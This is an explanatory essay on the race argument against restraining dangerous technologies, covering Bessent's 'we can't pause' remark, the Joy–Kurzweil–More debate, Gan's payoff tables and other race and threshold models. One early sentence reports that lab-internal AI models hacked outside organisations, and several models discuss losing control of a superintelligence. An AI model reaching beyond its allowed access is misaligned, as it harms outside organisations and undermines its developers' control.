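# The race argument against technology restraint: holdout states, biology and AI

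## The argument and where it comes from

The race argument is an objection to restraint in technology. It holds that a country should not give up a dangerous technology, or slow its work on it, because the country will not be safe if others carry on, and it may end up worse off than if it had never stopped. Engineers and philosophers made this argument about genetic engineering and nanotechnology a generation ago, and politicians now make it about artificial intelligence (AI). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said at a public event on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The remark appears in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that wants the two countries to discuss slowing down.

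In July, before Bessent spoke, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, disclosed that models still inside their laboratories had hacked outside organisations. That summer, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies also signed a letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "pace" the most advanced AI development. President Trump resisted such calls for much the same reason as Bessent. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported Trump's view that slowing down would help China catch up. The administration was still willing to talk to China. Within two weeks Bessent announced a US proposal for a system of notification about AI incidents. By November the two governments were preparing a dialogue on "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work), with shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The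 Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these measures would limit the speed of development.

### The premises

Bessent's two sentences lean on several claims that Bessent did not spell out. In full, the argument runs:

1. If anyone capable of developing the technology continues to work on it, the technology will arrive.
2. Someone will continue.
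3. Whoever continues will gain an advantage over those who stopped, or will endanger everyone, including those who stopped.
4. So those who hold back bear the cost of restraint without getting the safety.

Claims 1 to 3 are the premises and claim 4 is the conclusion. Restraint is a decision not to develop a technology, or to develop it more slowly. It is unilateral if one state does it, partial if some do, and universal if all do. A holdout is a state that refuses to join and openly continues developing the technology. Defection is broader, because a state defects whenever it develops the technology while others hold back, whether it never joined them or joined and then broke its promise. In Bessent's remark, the restraint is unilateral and China is the expected holdout.

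Premise 1 is about what technology allows, while premise 2 is a forecast about people, and its strength depends heavily on how many people could do the work. If only two or three governments can build the technology, diplomats can partly test the forecast by asking those governments. If any competent university laboratory can build it, premise 2 is close to certain.

Premise 3 combines two worries that have different consequences. One is that a rival gets ahead and uses its lead. The other is that the technology harms everybody, whoever builds it. At the extreme, the second worry concerns existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined in *Existential Risks* as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

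If the worry is shared danger, the conclusion is too strong. Suppose two countries are developing a technology and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 19 per cent. If one country stops, the chance falls to 10 per cent, which removes nearly half of the risk. The reduction is smaller if one country is more careful than the other and the careful one stops. If the careful country has a 2 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe and its reckless rival has an 18 per cent chance, the careful country's withdrawal lowers the total only from about 20 per cent to 18. If it would have used its lead to build defences for everyone, withdrawal could even raise the total. The effect of stopping therefore depends largely on who continues, and on whether a lead helps the leader to protect others.

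The worry about a rival's advantage needs its own support. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asks who "won" electricity, the car or the computer. Some inventors and companies became rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber, where a country that is behind has somewhat worse aircraft and can improve them by copying. Alexander allows an exception for an AI that improves itself so fast that rivals cannot close a lead of months. In that case, Alexander argues, nobody would have time to check that the AI still did what its makers wanted.

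Alexander, writing before GPT-5, doubted that the methods of the time would produce such a runaway. That doubt is less convincing now. By September 2026, as the Center for American Progress noted, a leading laboratory had said its models were already helping to automate the development of their successors. Alexander's conditional point has held up better. Anyone who thinks a lead in AI would be decisive has to explain what makes AI unlike electricity, and the usual explanation, very rapid self-improvement, is also a reason to fear losing control of it.

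If every state stopped, premise 2 would be false and the race argument would not apply. The argument can therefore count against universal restraint only as a claim that restraint which must be universal either never begins or does not last. A plan that works only if everyone joins lets any state ruin it by refusing, and a state that expects another to refuse has little reason to go first. If all do join, each may still be tempted to cheat, because a secret programme gives a bigger advantage when nobody else has one. Game theorists often model this temptation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Whether restraint fails in these ways is an empirical question, and the claim could be true of some technologies and not others.

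### Joy's proposal and the replies

Much of the modern debate goes back to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was not an obvious opponent of technology. Joy (2000) worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered virus or a microscopic machine that builds more of itself could keep spreading after a single mistake.

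Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. Moving into space would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. Defensive shields would take too long to build, and Joy thought their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. The remaining choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

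Joy warned that an arms race over these technologies was "perhaps the greatest risk", since such a race is very hard to end once it has started. But Joy thought habit, profit and the competitive desire to know were driving the work in 2000, when nobody was fighting a war for survival against an implacable enemy. Joy also had a historical reason for distrusting appeals to a rival. Fear that Hitler might get an atomic bomb had launched the American bomb project, yet the work continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum, as the first test was close.

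Joy cited biological weapons as a hopeful precedent, since the United States had unilaterally stopped developing them, without preconditions. By Joy's account, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but others could then easily copy them, so American work would mainly have created new threats to America. This challenges premise 3, the assumption that continuing makes a country stronger relative to its rivals. When a leading country's discoveries spread easily, continuing can weaken its position.

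Joy conceded that compliance would be hard to verify, and that it would be harder the more difficult it was to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear technology was fairly easy to monitor because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separable and instruments could detect radioactivity from tests. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and equipment serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and companies were developing them for the market. Joy expected verification to require inspections on an unprecedented scale, a way to protect trade secrets from the inspectors, and scientists willing to report their colleagues.

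The best-known reply came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped to alarm Joy. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but rejected Joy's remedy for three reasons. First, he argued, nanotechnology was the combined result of many projects with different aims, all making things smaller, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. Second, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations in a competitive world. Third, banning a broad field would push the work underground, out of reach of ethics and regulation, and give "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, a monopoly on the expertise.

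The economic point is premise 3 applied to money instead of weapons. The point about going underground describes a different mechanism, since it needs no foreign rival and would apply even in a country whose government had sincerely banned the work. Its strength depends on how easily the work can be hidden. Bostrom noted in 2002 that making nuclear weapons requires rare isotopes or large, recognisable plants, while making destructive nanomachines might need neither. Kurzweil's objection is strong for anything that fits in a college laboratory but much weaker for anything that needs a visible industrial site, a distinction he did not draw.

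Kurzweil accepted some restraint. He saw his disagreement with Joy as one of "granularity", meaning how narrow the restrictions should be. Kurzweil supported a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment, and he liked a design in which small machines would have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. In a letter to *Wired*, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), he added that narrow limits would not solve the problem but would give people more time to develop defences.

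The philosopher Max More took a harder line in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Joy had written of what might follow if humanity "could agree, as a species". More answered that six billion people do not and will not agree to give up technologies that offer them large benefits and military power, and he put the chance of global relinquishment at "practically zero". He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the power with the hateful and the ambitious. He also saw that Kurzweil's compromise has the same holdout problem, because less cautious developers will refuse even narrow limits. He concluded that open societies should speed up development to have the best defences.

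That last step goes beyond the race argument. Even if holding back does not make a country safe, it does not follow that going faster does, unless speed helps defence more than attack. Joy had given reasons to doubt this in the discussion of shields. More's evidence for premise 2 was also thin. It was mainly that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Joy and More each relied on a single case, one encouraging and the other discouraging, and neither looked closely at why the cases differed.

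People can oppose restraint without appealing to rivals. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, both men reject Joy's proposal, but Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, does so because people have been so bad at predicting where technologies will lead. On that view, a forecast of disaster is too weak a reason to give up a technology, even if every other country would do the same. An agreement with China would answer Bessent's objection but not Dertouzos's.

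### The technological completion conjecture

Some years later, Bostrom put forward a more exact version of premise 1, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) and again in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The EA Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture* gives nearly the same wording.

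The conjecture's condition concerns research effort in the world as a whole. If one country stops and others go on, the condition still holds, and the conjecture still predicts that the capability will arrive. This is premise 1, and it counts against unilateral restraint. Universal and lasting restraint on all research would break the condition, and the conjecture would then predict nothing. It therefore doesn't imply, as people sometimes think, that nothing can stop a technology whose time has come. Showing that universal restraint is impossible requires premise 2, a claim about governments and laboratories that is not part of the conjecture.

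Two other features limit what anyone can infer from the conjecture. First, it sets no date, so it is consistent with a thirty-year pause followed by a resumption, and thirty years might be enough to prepare. The lack of a date also makes the conjecture hard to refute, because a capability that has not appeared may still appear later. Second, it is about broad capabilities, not particular devices. If humanity can get a capability by a safe route or a dangerous one, the conjecture can hold without anyone taking the dangerous one, so it is consistent with Kurzweil's narrow limits.

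### Opposing restraint and demanding enforcement

Bessent and More used the premises to oppose restraint, arguing that others will continue, so we must as well. Many campaigners for a halt to AI development accept the same premises. They say that restraint by one country fails if others carry on, so they ask for an agreement that binds the others too. Alexander collected several such statements in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a mutual pause and the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. The activist group Pause AI asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, wants enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that none of them loses ground by agreeing, and does not ask any country to stop alone.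 David Krueger, who spoke at protests for a pause, describes a sequence in which company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then the rest of the world. The AI developer Anthropic has likewise called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

The two camps disagree about premise 2. Opponents of restraint treat "someone will continue" as a fact to plan around, while advocates of enforcement treat it as a forecast that holds under present conditions, which inspections, penalties or a credible offer to stop together might change. The Center for American Progress read Bessent's remark as a refusal based on the expectation that China would not cooperate. Chinese cooperation might therefore change the American position, though the think tank allowed that it might not. An opponent can reply that China would never sign,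 or would sign and cheat. Those are serious objections, and Alexander's patient speaker keeps offering to discuss them, but they are objections to a particular agreement and need evidence about that agreement, which the claim that a lone pause would fail does not provide.

Enforcement also has drawbacks. In More's view, adding coercion to relinquishment would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia". In a letter that *Responses to Joy in Wired* also reproduces, the novelist Vernor Vinge argued more narrowly that relinquishment is probably bad when it needs "nonrelinquished enforcement", meaning an enforcer who keeps what everyone else gives up. If catching a forbidden AI project takes an equally powerful AI, somebody has to be allowed to build that AI, and the other states have to trust whoever builds it.

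## When a rival's refusal makes restraint a losing choice

Bessent's claim that America cannot pause because China won't is right if pausing alone would leave America worse off than racing would. To test it, suppose two states can each either restrain themselves or advance the technology. Each state then faces four possible outcomes: both restrain, it alone advances, both advance, or it alone restrains.

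People who argue about races often compare only some of the possible outcomes. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson reasoned that a British railway alone would give Britain a defensive advantage, and that a Russian railway alone would leave Britain much worse off. If both countries built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would only have spent a good deal of money. By that reasoning, Britain should build. Nicholson did not mention the possibility that neither country would build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

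### Four payoffs

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for each of the four outcomes. Gan is writing about an agreement to pause frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the time), but the formulas would serve for any technology that offers power and endangers everyone. They use these quantities:

- Y is what survival is worth to a state, apart from any control over its rival.
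- Z is the extra value of strategic control.
- χ is the state's share of that control when neither side has got ahead by advancing alone.
- c is the cost of advancing and d the cost of restraint.
- p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a catastrophe when no state, one state or both states advance.

A catastrophe destroys Y and Z, but the state has still incurred its costs. Gan's illustrative numbers are Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = 0.5, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, with catastrophe probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

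| Outcome for one state | Formula | Gan's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| C: both restrain | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| T: it alone advances | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| R: both advance | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| S: it alone restrains | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

If only one state advances, it gets all of Z and the state that restrains gets none. Both face the same p₁, because a catastrophe caused by the advancing state would harm both equally.

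If the rival restrains, a state gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by restraining. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by restraining. Advancing is better in both cases, which makes it what game theorists call the dominant choice. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although both would get 2.5 if they both restrained. The order of the payoffs, T (3.2) > C (2.5) > R (1.0) > S (0.6), makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

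That result follows from two comparisons, which correspond to different parts of the race argument. R is larger than S, so a state that expects its rival to carry on should carry on too, which is Bessent's point. T is also larger than C, so a state would prefer to cheat even on a rival that keeps its word, and a treaty without monitoring would not hold. Either comparison can be reversed without changing the other.

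### Changing the danger

The calculations in the next table are not Gan's. They keep Gan's formulas, values and costs and change only the probabilities of catastrophe.

| p₀, p₁, p₂ | C | T | R | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 (Gan's baseline) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Assurance game |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Restraint is dominant |

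Suppose that one state racing alone is as dangerous as two, perhaps because a single accident anywhere is enough. Raising p₁ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers T to 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. Once p₁ exceeds 0.34, where T equals 2.5, a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. If the rival advances, the state still does better by advancing, since it gets 1.0 instead of 0.4. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to match the other's choice. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual advance, from which neither side would gain by departing alone.

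Which of the two outcomes the states reach depends on how much they trust each other. Restraint is better by 0.3 if the rival also restrains, but worse by 0.6 if the rival advances, so a state should restrain only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Bessent could therefore be entirely right about what America should do while it expects China to race, even in a game where both countries would rather stop.

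If a race between two states is even more dangerous, with p₂ at 0.7, R drops to 0.1, below the 0.4 a state gets by restraining alone. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does. A state whose rival refuses to stop still loses badly, but joining the race would make its prospects worse.

Gan's paper contains a general test for this. Joining a rival's race is worthwhile only if

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

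The left side is the share of control that the state recovers by racing, multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. The right side contains the extra cost of racing and the extra risk to everything else the state values. In the baseline the comparison is 1.2 against 0.8, so the state does better by joining. With risks of 0.4 and 0.7 it is 0.6 against 0.9, so the state does better by staying out. High risks also arise in Gan's simulation of an AI race, which uses a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project and has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan finds that at that level of risk the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's secret advance.

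If p₁ stays at 0.2 and p₂ is 0.7, then T is 3.2, C is 2.5, S is 0.6 and R is 0.1. Each state would most like to advance alone, but would rather stop than have both advance. Game theorists call this chicken. A state can win by convincing its rival that it will never stop, so a loud refusal may be a bargaining tactic and a poor guide to what that state would do if its rival kept advancing too.

### Changing the prize and the beliefs

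The size of the prize matters as much as the danger. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, and the baseline of Z = 4 is a strong assumption because it means a government values strategic control four times as much as everything else it gets from surviving. If Z is 1 and the baseline risks stay the same, C becomes 1.15, T 0.8, R 0.1 and S 0.6, and restraint is again dominant. Anyone who presents AI or a new weapon as a prisoner's dilemma is therefore making a claim about how much control it would bring, as well as how risky it is.

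The formulas also use the same p₁ for both states, although governments rarely think their rivals are as careful as they are. If a state puts the danger at 0.2 if it alone runs a programme and at 0.4 if only its rival does, then T is 3.2 and S is 0.4. With p₂ at 0.4, the prisoner's dilemma returns. Both states can believe that their own programme is the safer one, and then both will race, even if an outsider would judge either programme risky enough to make this an assurance game. Evidence that convinces a government that AI in general is dangerous may therefore do little to restrain it unless the government also believes that its own laboratories are dangerous.

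Some opponents of restraint would reject the whole table because they think stopping is bad even if everyone stops. Gan assumes that restraint costs less than development, but someone who expects the technology to bring cures and growth might set the cost of restraint far higher. If that cost exceeds 1.7 and the other baseline numbers stay the same, C falls below R. Both states then prefer racing over mutual restraint, so there is no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this structure, known as deadlock. In a single round, two players who both develop unsafely do better than two who both develop safely. Safe development by both gives the higher total only when the maximum risk over the whole race exceeds about 13 per cent.

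Published papers disagree about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma largely because they differ on what to count as a gain or loss to a state. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), on artificial general intelligence, defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That definition leaves out catastrophe, so under it a state that pauses alone always loses security. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first, both of which a supporter of racing might well accept. They argue that a race under these conditions would raise the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

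*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence. If the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty, both states race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and both pause when it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. When one state is well ahead, pausing can also be the leader's best choice even though the laggard races. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

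Treating restraint as a one-off choice ignores that rivals can watch each other and respond. Jervis points out that defecting is rational in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but that this no longer holds if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely. Whether that helps depends on whether there would be another round after someone won. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances steadily, with a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate danger, racing and a cautious pace are both equilibria, and at high danger only the cautious pace is. The firms care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results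 might carry over to the United States and China.

The rival's choice may also depend on what the first state does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma as supporters of racing see it, then objects that one state's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race. If so, comparing R with S is not enough, because a state that advances may give up a chance of C.

### Racing by cutting safety

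In Gan's game, a state either advances or restrains, and the level of danger follows from that. Real developers can also decide how carefully to work, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

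A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and the AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. This ranges from e = 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to e = 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability are large compared with anything a team can gain by lowering its safety, so skill matters more than corner-cutting.

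Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each has a chance of 1/n of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. The price is an extra risk of disaster of ε, which the team brings about only if it wins, so the expected price is ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the price. That happens at

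s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

This explains why more teams make the race more dangerous. Adding competitors leaves the gain from a small cut in safety unchanged, but lowers its price, since a team with one chance in five of winning causes the extra risk only in that one case. More enmity raises the gain. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

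| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, teams are in more danger when they know their own capability, and also when they know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability can tell whether it is weak. A weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose by being reckless, and when all the teams are weak, a reckless one wins. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. If the best two teams are separated by a gap Δ, the second can overtake only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The leader can stop it from trying by lowering its own safety to Δ/e. If Δ is tiny, the leader must give up nearly all its precautions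 to do this, although it wins in the end either way.

Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer because a weak team is less likely to win. With e = 1 and μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. When enmity and μ are both low, making all capabilities public can be safer than leaving each team to know only its own. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is not much use as a policy, because laboratories cannot unlearn what they know about their own capabilities.

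The disaster probabilities in the table also assume e = 1, the greatest enmity that Armstrong and colleagues allow, at which a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. That is a bleak assumption when the disaster might kill everyone. With e at 0.5, the risk for five teams that know nobody's capability falls from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the equilibria in which both states pause likewise depend on loss of control being worse than geopolitical defeat. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues also doesn't allow any team to drop out of the race. It best supports a narrower claim, that competitors who have already decided to build something will build it less carefully than they would like.

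### When knowing the rival's position helps

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin, and this assumption produces the paper's result on information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied two states and allowed for luck. A lead improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A lead of 0.1 in net performance gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when m = 1 and a chance of over 99 per cent when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

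Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous. When decisiveness is low, a small lead may not matter, so states have little reason to sacrifice safety for it. Decisiveness also determines whether openness between rivals helps. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. At high decisiveness, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of relaxing in uneven ones, so public information is riskier than private. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes the safer of the two below about m = 6. Luck matters most when rivals are level, so a state in a publicly known close race soon finds that cutting safety gains it very little, and it stops.

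Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 the United States learned that the true count was 40 American missiles to 4 Soviet ones, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented the rush if it had come earlier. Information had the opposite effect in the case of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but his government hurried after the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed that the race was close.

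These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they test it only weakly. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure. The missile build-up is better evidence of how many weapons a frightened state will buy than of how much safety it will give up to invent a new one.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests during the race, each state's own caution protects it less, so it invests less in safety. Safety falls to half of what it would otherwise be when neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both contribute equally to the risk. Laggards are not always reckless, though. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with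 the leader.

Fudenberg and Koh view openness more favourably because they consider what states or firms can do with the information. A firm that can hide its latest capabilities for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes a cautious pace harder to sustain. In the other two models, competitors choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what they later observe. Information that only shows rivals how close they are can frighten them into rushing, but information that arrives early enough for them to respond can support restraint.

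### The security dilemma

The discussion so far has assumed that each state knows what its rival wants. Real governments have to infer this, partly from what the rival builds, which creates what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. The British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right but had overlooked how vulnerable Germany was overseas.

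The dilemma can produce a race between states that both want to avoid one. Jervis begins with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, so the hunt is an assurance game. But a hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate will chase a rabbit himself, and if he voices his doubt, the others have more reason to do the same. With the payoffs in the table above, a state must be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will show restraint before restraint is its own better choice. If the rival builds a new laboratory, even purely for defence, the state's confidence could fall below that level.

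The more a state would suffer from restraining alone, the more confidence it needs that its rival will also hold back. Jervis thought fear of this outcome drives the dilemma more than anything else does. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Whether the United States was in that position was the central issue in its debate over rushing the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union moved ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The same disagreement arises over Alexander's question of whether a lead in AI would be decisive.

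The security dilemma depends on whether technology makes attack easier than defence and whether states can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. If states can tell them apart, peaceful states can recognise one another, an aggressor gives warning by acquiring the means of attack, and a treaty can ban those means while leaving defences alone. Jervis says this comes close to abolishing the dilemma, though a state may still be in danger if attack is much easier than defence.

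When offensive and defensive preparations look alike, states cannot tell whether a rival is peaceful or aggressive. This is tolerable if defence has the advantage, because an extra unit of strength protects its owner more than it threatens others. States can then react slowly, and two rivals can both be reasonably secure. Jervis thought most of history had been like this. If attack has the advantage, the position is "doubly dangerous", because no state can make itself safe without threatening another, and whoever moves first in a crisis gains an advantage. Europe before 1914 came close to this, partly because its leaders misjudged the technology of the day and thought attack had the advantage. Jervis believed that France and Germany could both have made themselves secure behind strong defences.

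Research is especially hard to sort into offence and defence. Jervis gives the example of missile submarines, which made good defensive weapons because they could retaliate after an attack but were poorly suited to destroying the other side's submarines. A country could try to reassure its rival by giving up research into hunting submarines, but then it would not know whether its own submarines were safe, or how to protect them if the rival found a way to track them. It therefore has a sound defensive reason to do the same research it would do if it were planning to strike first.

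## How one refusal spreads to other states

If one of two rivals refuses restraint, the other has a single decision to make. Among ten or twenty states, the claim that one holdout ruins restraint could mean three things, and each calls for a different response.

The holdout may harm everyone directly, even if no other state copies it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost 1°C.

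The holdout may instead gain an advantage that makes other states unwilling to keep holding back. Only this case produces a cascade, in which one of those states defects, which leaves a third state more exposed, so it defects too, and so on until restraint collapses.

The holdout may instead free ride, benefiting from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited the emissions of only the 38 wealthiest countries. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of the same name, reports Barrett's view that this gave more than 150 other countries an incentive to free ride.

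Other states have to stop a holdout that causes harm directly. If the danger is that more states will follow it, they only have to keep one another from doing so, and they can often tolerate a free rider.

### Ten states and their thresholds

One refusal can spread only if some states would hold back as long as enough others did. In a prisoner's dilemma, no state would, so restraint never begins. An agreement that unravels one member at a time is closer to an assurance game whose players differ in how much defection they will tolerate.

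The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such differences add up in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must make a choice before that person makes it too, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks. He adapted the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it to study how residents leave a neighbourhood as others of their own race move out.

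Suppose ten states have agreed not to develop a technology, and each will defect once a certain number of the others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one state at each. The state with threshold 0 defects whatever the others do. Its defection is enough for the state with threshold 1, those two are enough for the state with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have defected. If the state with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first state would still defect, but no others would follow, because each would need at least two defections first.

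The same counting works for any set of thresholds. Each step counts the states whose threshold is no higher than the number that have already defected, and the process ends when the count no longer rises.

| Thresholds of the ten states | What has changed | Final number of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Starting case | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | 1 |
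| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | One threshold raised from 5 to 6 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Threshold raised from 1 to 2, but the most patient state becomes a second holdout | 10 |
| 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Two thresholds raised to 3, with the same second holdout | 2 |

The fourth row shows that a gap wide enough to stop refusal spreading from one holdout fails when there are two. A change of government in the most patient state would be enough to make restraint collapse across the group. To withstand two holdouts, the group needs a wider gap, which here means raising two thresholds instead of one.

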